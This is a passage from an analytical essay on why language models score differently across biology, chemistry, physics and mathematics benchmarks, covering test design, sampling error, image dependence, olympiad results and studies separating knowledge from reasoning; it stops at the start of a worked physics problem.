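o1's biology score of 69% has a standard error of about 11 points, so its true score is plausibly between roughly 48% and 90%. Its physics score of 92.8%, on 86 questions, has a standard error of less than 3 points. o1 probably is better at the physics questions than the biology ones, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 45 points, compared with the measured 24. Running the model many times reduces the variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty from having so few biology questions. The test would need about 240 biology questions to reduce that standard error to 3 points.

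Newer models have made the test even less useful for comparing subjects. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. Its biology score could be anywhere from 63%, if all seven were in biology, to 100%, if none were. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because leading models score about 95% (*GPQA Diamond*). The research organisation Epoch AI also calls it saturated in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), along with many similar tests in mathematics and programming.

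### Sorting questions by the thinking they require

A subject score is an average over many kinds of question, so it also depends on how many of each kind the testers include. The labels in the *STEMVerse* collection show how much this matters. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B-Instruct, in percent, for the three main labels:

| Label | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
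| Remember | 41.6 | 49.1 | 52.9 | 79.0 |
| Apply | 31.7 | 26.6 | 26.3 | 63.5 |
| Analyze | 61.4 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 39.5 |

Biology is the model's worst subject on questions labelled "remember", its second best on "apply" and its best on "analyze". Whether the model appears better at biology or physics therefore depends on whether the test measures recall or analysis. Within biology, its scores on "apply" and "analyze" questions differ by 30 points, which is more than the gap between biology and physics under any label.

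The mix of labels also differs between subjects. The published percentages imply that 604 of the 1,652 biology questions are labeled "remember". In physics the number is about 140, although the collection has more than three times as many physics questions.

A model's average physics score depends heavily on which questions count as physics. One model scored 32% in classical mechanics but 83% on physics questions in the category "Others", which probably come mostly from a test of everyday common sense. Two testers could therefore give the same model very different physics scores without either making a mistake.

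Sorting the questions doesn't remove the gap. All 16 small open models that Li and colleagues tested did better in biology than in physics on questions labelled "analyze", but 11 of them did better in physics on "remember" questions. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that biology's lead comes from recall.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the labels and mostly agreed with them, but an "analyze" question from a school-level biology test may still be much easier than one from a graduate-level physics test.

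### What flawed tests cannot explain

Defective questions lower a strong model's score about as much as a weak one's, so errors in a test can't explain why one model does much better than another on the same questions. Chinchilla scored 80% in high school biology on MMLU and 36% in high school physics. If it had been equally good at both subjects, more than half of the physics questions would have to be defective. But GPT-4o later answered about 71% of a sample of those physics questions correctly, so most of them were sound and Chinchilla couldn't answer many of them.

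The same argument applies to *UGPhysics*. The auditors found defects in 18 of the 100 questions they sampled, but GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% on that sample before they corrected anything. GPT-4o solved only 31% of the test's derivations and 63% of its recall questions. The marking improved between the two evaluations, which explains some of the difference in the models' scores, but bad questions can't explain most of it.

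Errors in a test also cannot explain why a model's scores change when it approaches the same test differently. In *AGIEval*, chain-of-thought prompting halved the gap between GPT-4's biology and physics scores, although the questions and reference answers stayed the same.

This view therefore explains recent scores much better than early ones. The older models had a real weakness in physics and mathematics, and errors of a few percent in the tests made little difference to gaps of 30 or 40 points. Errors in the audited physics tests account for most of the marks that the leading models of 2026 lost on them. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two subjects on a difficult test now means little unless experts have checked the questions in both.

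Some of GPT-5.6-Sol's remaining mistakes were real. On the corrected tests, it got 45 questions wrong in at least three of four attempts, including 19 of the 116 in HLE-Physics. In one of these, it had to add three numbers called symmetry factors. It found all three correctly in every attempt, but then added their reciprocals instead.

Ansari and colleagues also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Similar agents had already solved open problems in mathematics, but in physics they made considerably less progress and fully solved none. Wrong answer keys can't explain the difference, because open problems don't have answer keys. But the trial was small and informal, and nobody had matched the physics problems in difficulty with the mathematical ones. Physics may be harder for models at this level, or its open problems may more often lack a precise statement of what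 would count as a solution.

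## Whether the order of subjects has reversed

The three views imply different results for the newest models. If the number of steps determines the scores, biology should still lead wherever physics and mathematics problems require enough steps. If training determines them, mathematics should have overtaken biology, with physics close behind. If the tests determine them, the order should change from one test to another, even for the same model.

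GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, took three tests with separate subject scores. Zhao and colleagues gave it science olympiad exams, and *BLUEX v2* includes its written answers to Brazilian entrance exams. Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-ρ*, tested it on school-level problems that nobody can solve without looking at a picture. These are its scores in percent:

| Test | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Mathematics |
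|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad exams (Zhao and colleagues) | 79.0 | 61.9 | 69.5 | – |
| Brazilian entrance exams (*BLUEX v2*) | 90.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| Problems with a picture, in English (Azmi and colleagues) | 72.2 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 90.3 |

Biology is GPT-5.4's best subject on the first two tests and its worst on the third. The testers may have used different settings, such as how long the model could think, but most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

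### Thirteen olympiad exams

*ScienceArena* consists of seven physics exams, five chemistry exams and one biology exam, all from olympiads for school pupils. Zhao and colleagues tested fourteen models dating from December 2025 to May 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, with 95.1% in biology, 89.5% in physics and 86.3% in chemistry.

If each exam counts equally within its subject, ten of the fourteen models scored higher in biology than in physics, and the other four scored higher in physics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of those four, averaged 81% in physics, 73% in chemistry and 72% in biology. All fourteen models scored lower in chemistry than in physics, two of them by less than a point.

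The four models that did better in physics all work only with text. All eight models that accept images scored higher on the biology exam than any of the six that don't, but the two groups' physics scores overlap. The Chinese company Alibaba has a model in each group. Its Qwen3.6-Plus, which accepts images, scored 91% in biology and 78% in physics. The newer Qwen3.7-Max, which Zhao and colleagues could use only with text, scored 77% in biology and 83% in physics.

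This is puzzling, because every model received the biology exam as text. Training on images may also help a model understand written descriptions of figures, but the models differ in many other ways, so the cause is uncertain. On the same exams, one model can score higher in biology than in physics while another from the same company scores higher in physics.

The marking also affects the order, because only the biology exam has a fixed answer key and a language model marks the rest. On two exams from 2025, each model's automatic total came within one point of the total that olympiad medallists gave it. Zhao and colleagues then had six models mark the same answers, which Gemini 3.5 Flash had written for the 2026 international physics and chemistry exams. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave its own answers 99% in physics and 93% in chemistry. GPT-5.5 gave them 94% in physics and 95% in chemistry, which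 puts chemistry first.

In physics and chemistry, the models answered one part of a problem at a time. Zhao and colleagues compared this with asking for the whole solution at once, using four models and four exams, and scores were higher with the part-by-part method in all 16 cases. On the 2025 international chemistry exam, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42 marks out of 60 part by part and 31 when asked for whole solutions. A pupil who pastes in a whole problem may therefore get worse answers in these two subjects than the main scores suggest.

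### Comparison with human competitors

A score of 95% in one olympiad may be a smaller achievement than 82% in another, because the exams differ in difficulty. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with human competitors in three of the international exams. Scores are percentages of full marks, and the last two columns show how many of the fourteen models did as well as the human competitors.

| Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human winner | Gold-medal threshold | Models above the winner | Models at gold level |
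|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 2023 | 95.1 | 87.3 | 78.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Physics, 2025 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 78.0 | 1 | 6 |
| Chemistry, 2025 | 81.6 | 95.2 | 61.0 | 0 | 8 |

On these three exams alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in physics than in biology. Its overall physics average is lower mainly because it scored only 75% on the European exam and 67% on the Nordic-Baltic one.

The model did best in biology when measured against the human winners. It beat the biology winner by 8 percentage points and the physics winner by 1, but finished 14 points behind the chemistry winner. The order reverses when it is measured against the gold-medal thresholds, which it exceeded by 21 points in chemistry, 20 in physics and 17 in biology.

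Neither comparison is fully fair. The winner's score depends on one exceptional pupil, and the physics winner was so close to full marks that no model could beat that score by much. The gold threshold reflects the performance of many pupils, but different pupils enter each olympiad, and each olympiad has its own rules for awarding medals.

An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored higher in physics than in chemistry but did about equally well in both relative to the gold thresholds. Google released it in June 2025, before that July's physics and chemistry exams, so it can't have seen the questions in training. It scored 80% in physics and 61% in chemistry, and each score was just above the gold threshold for that exam.

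### Stereochemistry and other weak points

Scores differ much more within chemistry than between subjects. Across all the models, the average score was 34.7% in stereochemistry (the arrangement of atoms in space), 57% for coordination compounds, in which other molecules or ions surround a metal atom, and 72% for the structures of organic molecules. In physical chemistry, the most mathematical branch, it was 78%, close to the average in electromagnetism. Models therefore lose marks in chemistry more because of molecular structures than calculations.

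Questions that depend on visual information also explain why models score lower in chemistry than in physics. Models averaged 63% in chemistry and 78% in physics on these questions, but 83% in chemistry and 80% in physics on the rest.

In biology, the models did best in biochemistry (91%) and molecular genetics (86%). They did worse in bioinformatics and statistics (77%) and in interpreting experimental data (64%). This order fits the idea that models are good at biology when it requires recall, but the score for experimental data is very weak evidence because it comes from only 14 marked answers, which may be one question answered by each of the 14 models.

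The medallists who marked the 2025 physics and chemistry answers also commented on them. In one physics question, GPT-5 derived the right theory but read the wrong point off a graph, and got 0.3 marks out of 0.5. In another, it overlooked a condition on the total force and got no marks for two parts. Its equations were consistent with one another but described the wrong physical situation.

In chemistry, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a molecular formula in the exam paper might contain a typing error. It then used the wrong carbon skeleton, the chain or ring of carbon atoms that forms a molecule's base, and earned no marks. In a later part of the same problem, some of its account of the reactions was reasonable, but it used the wrong skeleton again and lost the marks for three of the molecules.

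The models lost some chemistry marks because they had to describe molecules in words, whereas pupils draw them. When a description was too vague to identify the molecule, the marker gave no credit. Physics markers sometimes gave GPT-5 credit for describing a graph clearly instead of drawing it.

The biology mistakes were different. One question gave four hypotheses about how guppies choose mates and required matching each to the experiment that would test it. Several strong models matched two correctly and swapped the other two. They mixed up what those two experiments were designed to rule out, although the facts about guppies were not obscure.

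### Questions with and without their pictures

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the models needed the pictures. They chose four questions in each subject that referred to a picture and gave them to 12 models in three versions: with the picture, with an accurate written description of it, and with neither. Each model answered each version four times. These are the average scores in percent:

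| Subject | With the picture | With a description | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 85.8 | 85.0 | 76.5 |
| Physics | 78.8 | 81.6 | 55.5 |
| Chemistry | 53.7 | 48.7 | 17.7 |

Without any visual information, the average score fell by 36 points in chemistry and 23 in physics, but by only 9 in biology. The models could apparently answer much of the biology from general knowledge or the rest of the text, or by guessing among the options. Four questions per subject are too few for precise figures, but the difference between chemistry and biology is very large.

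This helps explain why models score so badly on biology in *Sci-ρ*. Azmi and colleagues used only problems that can't be solved without their pictures, and about 90% of the problems have a short answer, usually a number. Most come from exams for pupils of about 16 to 18 or follow the same syllabus. The researchers wrote each problem as a small program that can change the numbers, shapes, colours or patterns, and used it to generate ten versions.

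All 17 models tested had their lowest average score in biology, behind mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. The models were also inconsistent across versions of the same problem. GPT-5.4 answered 72% of the biology versions correctly, but it got all ten versions right for only 11 of the 23 biology problems, compared with 165 of 195 in physics.

GPT-5.4's biology score is based on only 23 problems, so it has a standard error of up to 9 points. The 22-point gap between its biology and physics scores is probably real, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The ten versions of each problem add little precision because they all test the same idea.

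The researchers examined 52 problems that GPT-5.4 had got wrong in at least one version. It had misread the picture in 63.5% of them, used wrong knowledge or logic in 28.8%, and miscalculated in 7.7%. They did not separate these causes by subject, but biology's low score probably comes largely from misreading diagrams rather than from a lack of biological knowledge. The model also failed 37 of the 100 versions in which only colours changed, compared with fewer than one in ten for every other kind of change.

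*ScienceArena* and *Sci-ρ* therefore contradict each other less than their rankings suggest. Models could answer most of the olympiad biology questions without looking at the pictures, while *Sci-ρ* excluded every biology question they could answer that way.

### Mathematics last in Brazil

The order has not reversed in *BLUEX v2*, where all 21 models scored higher in biology than in mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 93.4% in biology, 89.7% in chemistry, 88.3% in physics and 86.7% in mathematics.

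The gap between biology and mathematics is much smaller for strong models. On average, the five weakest models scored 17 points higher in biology than in mathematics, and the other sixteen scored 7 points higher. The average for all 21 models therefore exaggerates how weak current models are in mathematics. The step-based view predicts this change, because a lower error rate per step raises scores most on long problems.

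All 21 models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the order than it may seem. If the mathematics questions happened to be harder than the biology ones, every model would show a gap. The paper doesn't give human candidates' scores by subject, so we can't tell whether the mathematics questions were harder.

The marking may favour biology too. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian language model, split each official answer into separate points and gave credit for every point it found in a response. A biology explanation with one mistake can still cover most of the points, while a slip in algebra can make every later step wrong. The paper makes the same argument about written explanations in general. People who checked a sample of the marking also found that Sabiá-4 gave slightly too much credit.

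Pictures are another possible cause. More than half of the questions include one, but the models received only captions written by a small Gemini model. A geometry problem may become impossible if the caption leaves out one angle or length, whereas a model can often use general knowledge to fill a gap in the description of a cell. Models scored about half a point out of 10 lower on questions with pictures than on the others, but the paper does not break this difference down by subject.

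These explanations may account for much of the remaining gap of only 6 or 7 points between the strongest models' biology and mathematics scores. They are less convincing for the weakest models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49% in biology and 31% in mathematics, much like the models of 2023.

### Tests made from problems that models fail

On GPQA Diamond, o1 did much better in physics than in biology, but the best models in 2026 get only a handful of the questions wrong, so the test is now of little use for ranking the subjects. Several newer tests are harder, partly because their makers removed questions that existing models could answer. Removing those questions distorts comparisons between subjects, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam.

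*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI built with olympiad medallists and working scientists. One public set has 100 short-answer questions at olympiad level, and the other has 60 research tasks. A language model marks each research answer out of 10, and a score of at least 7 counts as correct. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set.

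Models did best in chemistry on both the olympiad and research sets of *FrontierScience*. Physics came second and biology last on the olympiad set, but they swapped places on the research set. Chemistry was the weakest subject in *ScienceArena*, even though both tests use olympiad-level problems. The form of the answers may explain the difference. The reference answer to a sample *FrontierScience* chemistry question gives each molecule's chemical name and standard text codes, which suit a language model better than a drawing does.

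The differences between subjects were small, and the research set has only 20 tasks per subject. A score of 25% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, so the order of biology and physics could easily be due to chance. The olympiad set also has fewer biology questions, because it was harder to write biology questions with a short answer that a program or model could check.

While developing the test, the writers discarded or changed olympiad questions that OpenAI's internal models had answered correctly. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) says this probably makes the test somewhat harder for OpenAI's models than for others.

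*ATLAS* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, applied a similar rule to 798 original questions in seven subjects. It kept a question only if a group of strong reasoning models answered it correctly in at most four of ten attempts. This rule makes scores more similar across subjects because it leaves only questions that models usually fail in every subject.

The questions are also spread unevenly across topics within each subject. Of the 102 biology questions, 59 are in genetics and bioinformatics, while only 8 of the 117 chemistry questions are in organic chemistry, where models have great trouble with molecular structures. A chemistry score from *ATLAS* therefore measures something quite different from one in *ScienceArena*.

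*ATLAS* is more useful for comparing models. GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy, at about 43%, and led in every subject except computer science, where xAI's Grok-4 came first. A Qwen3 model came second in mathematics on one set of questions but did relatively badly in most other subjects. All the models answered the same questions, so these differences must come from the models, most likely from their training.

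*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) divides real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics into typical situations and bases its questions on those. But a biology project and a physics project may not be equally difficult, so such a test can't rank the subjects by itself.

In June 2026 OpenAI released LifeSciBench, a test for the life sciences alone. Its tasks include weighing conflicting results, designing experiments and finding out why a laboratory procedure has failed (OpenAI, *Introducing LifeSciBench*, 2026). Liu, Ho and colleagues considered most earlier biology tests too narrow and too focused on knowledge, so they collected 750 such tasks from experts (*LifeSciBench*). If they are right, the high biology scores of earlier years partly reflect the choice of easy questions. But LifeSciBench has no matching tasks in physics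 or mathematics, so it cannot show which subject models are better at.

### How far mathematics has moved

Mathematics has changed more than any other subject. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult original problems, some at research level, with answers that a program can check. Models reached 94% on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which compares 18 months of AI forecasts with the results. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he had predicted only 32% by the end of the year.

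The FrontierMath result casts doubt on the usual explanation for the Brazilian results. Entrance exams for school leavers are far easier than FrontierMath, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 13% of the marks on their mathematics questions. Later models achieved the FrontierMath result, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was only about seven months old by then. Many of its lost marks are more likely due to inadequate captions or marking than to an inability to follow a school-level calculation.

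AI has also solved open problems, including the invariant subspace problem, which was open for decades until December 2026. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only the zero vector. An operator here is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector.

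*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that resolves the problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

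A model that made frequent, uncorrected mistakes could not reliably produce work like this, so models must now either make very few mistakes or find and repair most of them. Both explanations are compatible with the step-based view, but either one makes it unlikely that long derivations are a basic weakness of language models.

The training view explains the progress better. Programs can check the answers to mathematical problems and, increasingly, whole proofs, so developers can give models an enormous amount of practice. Agents have made less progress on open problems in physics, where programs often can't check the answers.

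A solved problem is weak evidence about a model's average performance. A developer can run a model many times and publish the one proof that works, so a published proof is closer to a pass@k result than to a mean@k result. The FrontierMath score is better evidence because it also counts failures. But there is no biology test of matching difficulty, so even a score of 94% doesn't show whether models are now better at mathematics than at biology.

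### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair comparison would start with an exam that the same people take in all four subjects. Researchers could then match each biology question with a chemistry, physics and mathematics question that the same share of candidates answered correctly. Every question would need a short answer, with no options to choose from, and the researchers would have to treat pictures the same way in every subject. Experts would check the questions and reference answers before the researchers tested any models.

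The experts would also write out a solution to each question and count its steps, including any facts that the solver has to recall. Some matched questions should have the same number of steps, and others should have more steps in physics and mathematics. The three views predict different results for a model that has had much more checkable practice in mathematics and physics than in biology:

| View | Same number of steps | More steps in physics and mathematics |
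|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning is difficult | No gap | Biology ahead |
| Training decides | Mathematics and physics ahead | Mathematics and physics may still be ahead |
| The tests cause the gaps | No gap | No gap |

If models answer about 90% of questions correctly, each subject needs about 290 questions for a 5-point gap to equal two standard errors. *Sci-ρ* has 23 biology problems, and *ScienceArena* has a single biology exam. Researchers should also test models from several developers, because the order will differ between them if the training view is right.

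Matching questions by human difficulty can favour the model in biology, even if it never makes a mistake in physics that a good pupil would avoid. A biology question may be hard for pupils only because few of them remember an obscure fact, which a model may have read thousands of times. A physics question may be equally hard for them because it takes ten steps. The researchers would therefore have to record why people get each question wrong, and compare questions that people get wrong for the same reason.

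## Whether wrong answers come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning

Researchers can't tell from a subject score whether a model lacked knowledge or reasoned badly, though low scores in physics and mathematics are usually attributed to faulty reasoning. They can test this by giving the model the facts it needs and seeing whether it improves, or by checking the facts and the inferences in its chain of thought separately. They can also change part of the model or its training to alter either knowledge or reasoning, and measure the effect on the other.

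### Supplying the facts

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 15,567 questions from ten existing tests into a collection called SciReas. They had two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, answer the questions with a little thinking and with a lot. On 1,260 questions, at least one model failed with little thinking but succeeded with more. These questions form a harder set called SciReas-Pro.

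With extra thinking, the models corrected their wrong answers to about 11% of the mathematics questions, 8% of the physics questions, and 6% each of the chemistry and biology questions. Most of the corrected biology questions were puzzles about DNA and protein sequences, and without them biology's share falls below 4%. This order fits the usual explanation that faulty reasoning causes more of the errors in mathematics and missing knowledge causes more of those in biology. But the shares also depend on how many questions the models got wrong at first in each subject.

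The second part of the study, called KRUX, tests the role of knowledge more directly:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answers a question and writes out its chain of thought.
2. A language model extracts the general facts from that chain, leaving out the answer and any details of the question.
3. The model under test receives these facts, followed by the question.

If giving a model the relevant facts raises its score, it had lacked those facts or failed to recall them. Li and colleagues take the errors that remain as a sign of faulty reasoning.

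They tested small Qwen and Llama models, and versions of these that they had trained on R1's worked solutions. The table shows the Qwen results in percent. GPQA is the full question set from which GPQA Diamond is drawn, and LabBench covers practical biology, such as laboratory procedures and cloning. "Own facts" come from the tested model's chain of thought and serve as a control.

| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | LabBench, own facts | LabBench, R1's facts |
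|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 | 47.2 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Trained on mathematics | 39.5 | 53.5 | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Trained on science | 41.6 | 52.5 | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| Trained on both | 40.8 | 54.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

On GPQA, the original model scored higher when given R1's facts than any of the trained versions did without them. But reasoning also mattered, since the version trained on mathematics beat the original by 6 points when both had R1's facts.

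On LabBench, training in reasoning changed the score by at most 3 points, while facts from R1 raised it by 10 to 12. In practical biology, these small models seem to have lacked facts more than reasoning. This fits poorly with the usual explanation, which assumes that models already have the facts they need in biology, though that may be true for school exams.

The main objection is that choosing the relevant facts is part of solving a problem, and R1 had already chosen them. One GPQA question asks which of four structures a gene therapy does not involve. R1's list describes the therapy's molecules as "antisense", which is one of the options, and says that two of the others play no direct part in the process. A model could narrow down the answer from the list alone. Li and colleagues checked 300 chains and found no list that gave away an answer, but a list can help a model a great deal without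 giving the answer away.

They also mixed the right facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, this cut Qwen's gain from 9.8 to 5.9 points and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. Most of the gain therefore remained when the models had to find the relevant facts themselves. The part that was lost may have come from R1 selecting those facts for them, although a longer prompt can also distract a model.

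### Facts that a model has but does not recall

R1's facts could have been new to the models or could have helped them recall facts they had already learned. Li and colleagues tested this with the version of Qwen trained on mathematics. They turned facts from its chains of thought into multiple-choice questions and gave these to both the trained version and the original. On the facts from GPQA, the original scored 72.3% and the trained version 73.0%, so the training had added almost no new facts. Yet giving the trained version's facts to the original raised the original's MMLU-Pro score from 59.0% to 63.7%. Training on mathematics had apparently made the model better at recalling science it had already learned.

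However, recognising a fact among several options is easier than recalling it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed the fact. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig there.

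GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without thinking. Across the models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall without it. The leading models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but recalled them much less often. If the same is true of science, a model that fails a question about an obscure protein may well have the fact stored in its weights.

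Thinking helps with such questions, which is surprising because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. On 1,000 short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% with thinking off. When the researchers switched thinking on but replaced the chain of thought with "Let me think.", repeated to the original length, the score rose to 26.2%. The extra computation therefore helped even though the text contained no facts or reasoning.

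The content of the chain helped as well. The model tended to list facts related to the question, and these made the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues removed any statement that gave the answer, put only the remaining facts in the prompt, and switched thinking off. This recovered most of the improvement that thinking had brought over repeated attempts. But chains containing invented facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

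There is also a theoretical reason to expect writing out intermediate steps to help when a question links several facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that answering such questions directly takes a larger network than recalling a single fact. In that model, a network large enough to recall a single fact can also answer these questions if it writes out each link.

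These findings complicate the results from SciReas-Pro. Li and colleagues examined a sample of the wrong answers that models gave after little thinking, and attributed 90% of them to faulty reasoning. But if thinking also helps models recall facts, some of those errors may have been failures of recall. Sprague and colleagues found that chains of thought barely helped outside mathematics and logic, but they tested standard models, often on multiple-choice questions, where recognising the answer is enough.

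### Checking facts and inferences separately

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares medicine with mathematics by examining each step in a chain of thought. GPT-4o divides the chain into steps, and the researchers then calculate two scores:

- The *Knowledge Index* is the share of steps whose facts agree with medical textbooks.
- *Information Gain* measures how much closer each step brings the reader to the answer. After every step, a separate language model estimates how likely the correct answer now is. The score is the average fall in perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the correct answer is to that model.

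A true but irrelevant statement raises the Knowledge Index without adding information. A model can also make a false statement that still leads towards the right answer.

The researchers applied both measures to versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Some versions had learned to imitate worked medical answers, and some then had reinforcement learning as well. These are the averages over five medical tests:

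| Starting model and training | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation | 52.8% | 63.4 | 2.347 |
| Qwen, imitation and reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.2 | 2.348 |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs, imitation | 38.1% | 56.5 | 2.249 |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs, imitation and reinforcement learning | 31.5% | 54.3 | 2.309 |

Accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain on four of the five tests. The researchers conclude that medicine depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. But this conclusion is based on a few versions of one small model, and the table shows that the two measures leave much of the change in accuracy unexplained. Reinforcement learning raised the ordinary Qwen model's accuracy by 7 points while both measures barely changed. In the other model, Information Gain rose as accuracy fell.

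In mathematics, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 40.5% to 61.7%, while imitation raised it only to 51.9%. The paper reports that imitation did better in medicine, though its figures for this are inconsistent. It gives no Knowledge Index for mathematics, so it can't show that facts matter less there.

Reinforcement learning alone raised the Knowledge Index in medicine from 49.7 to 60.2, although the model received feedback only on whether its final answers were right. The researchers attribute the gain to the model learning to avoid lines of reasoning that contained false facts. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that practice in reasoning improves recall.

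### Arithmetic that behaves like memory

Another way to separate the two abilities is to damage one and test the other. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. Changing a model's weights slightly in some directions affects its predictions on all kinds of text, while changing them in other directions matters for only a few passages. The researchers ranked the directions by their average effect and removed the lower-ranked ones from three layers.

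The model lost almost all of its ability to recite memorised passages. It kept 95–106% of its earlier score on tests of logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74–86% on factual questions answered from memory, and only 66–74% in mathematics.

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both before and after the change, the model correctly worked out 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, and wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. It gave the total as 260 before the change and 220 afterwards.

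In the model Merullo and colleagues studied, arithmetic was more like recall than reasoning, although it is usually classed as reasoning. Both arithmetic and recall relied on directions that matter for few texts, though not necessarily the same ones. Nikankin and colleagues' finding that Llama adds and subtracts with many narrow rules is consistent with this. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether their model had memorised sums or used specialised directions to calculate them. Either way, a small model may score low in mathematics partly because it stores number facts poorly, even if it plans its solutions well.

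### Setting up a physics problem and solving it

A physics solution has two stages. The solver first decides which objects, forces, laws and assumptions matter, and then does the algebra and arithmetic. In the skier problem, the first stage ends with the equation for the forces along the slope.

In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the first stage, in which a model describes the physical situation, while keeping the solver the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, solved 72 of 400 problems unaided, 80 when it first wrote its own description, and 154 when a stronger model wrote the description.

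Setting up the problem was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the model still failed 246 problems with the stronger model's help. Some of the stronger model's descriptions may also have been wrong. A description contains equations as well as laws, so it supplies a good deal of reasoning along with the knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues also trained several models to describe the situation before calculating. On PhysReason, a set of exam and competition problems, this raised the score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 17.3% to 22.9%, compared with reinforcement learning alone. The score of the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B fell slightly, from 54.0% to 53.3%. One reason may be that this model was already correcting its own work. Before any of this training, 62% of its sampled responses contained words such as "wait" or "verify", but only 1% did after it had learned to imitate the descriptions.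 After learning to imitate them, the model did better than the original when responses had to be short, but the original caught up when longer responses were allowed.

*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a bad set-up can spoil the rest of a solution. In one problem, a ball rolls along a horizontal rail and then down a quarter-circle into an electric field. A model gave the two ends of the horizontal rail different heights. This made the square of the ball's speed negative, which is impossible. The model then removed the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of correcting the heights.

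To reduce such errors, the researchers trained models with separate rewards for setting up a problem and solving it. The set-up reward depends on how well the model's laws, equations and assumptions match a reference. For the solving reward, a program turns the derivation into code and tests it, for example by checking conservation laws or changing an input to see whether the result changes correctly. The table shows scores on PhysReason, in percent, for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Training also rewarded all the models for correct final answers.

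| Reward | 4B, knowledge problems | 4B, difficult problems | 4B, all | 8B, knowledge problems | 8B, difficult problems | 8B, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 52.0 | 14.2 | 30.4 | 47.3 | 17.5 | 32.8 |
| Set-up | 68.0 | 19.8 | 43.0 | 63.0 | 17.6 | 44.0 |
| Solving | 60.7 | 20.6 | 42.5 | 66.0 | 24.2 | 45.3 |
| Both | 61.3 | 23.1 | 44.8 | 64.0 | 23.9 | 47.9 |

Yang and colleagues argue that the solving reward helps most with long derivations, and the set-up reward with choosing the right law. The evidence for this is mixed. The solving reward did better on difficult problems by almost 7 points in the larger model, but by less than 1 in the smaller. The set-up reward was ahead on knowledge problems in the smaller model but behind in the larger. The test had only about 120 problems in four categories, so a few problems could account for any of these differences.

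The overall scores are more informative. Either reward alone raised the total by 11 to 13 points over rewarding only the final answer, but both together raised it by only 14 or 15. If the rewards had corrected separate faults, the combined gain should have been closer to the sum of their separate gains. Part of the overlap may come from the worked examples, which the researchers had rewritten in two stages for every model that received either reward. But the overlap also suggests that the two stages are hard to train separately.

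### A law used outside its conditions

*A 10 g bullet travelling at 300 m/s lodges in a block hanging from a string. The bullet and block together have a mass of 2.00 kg. How high does the block swing?*

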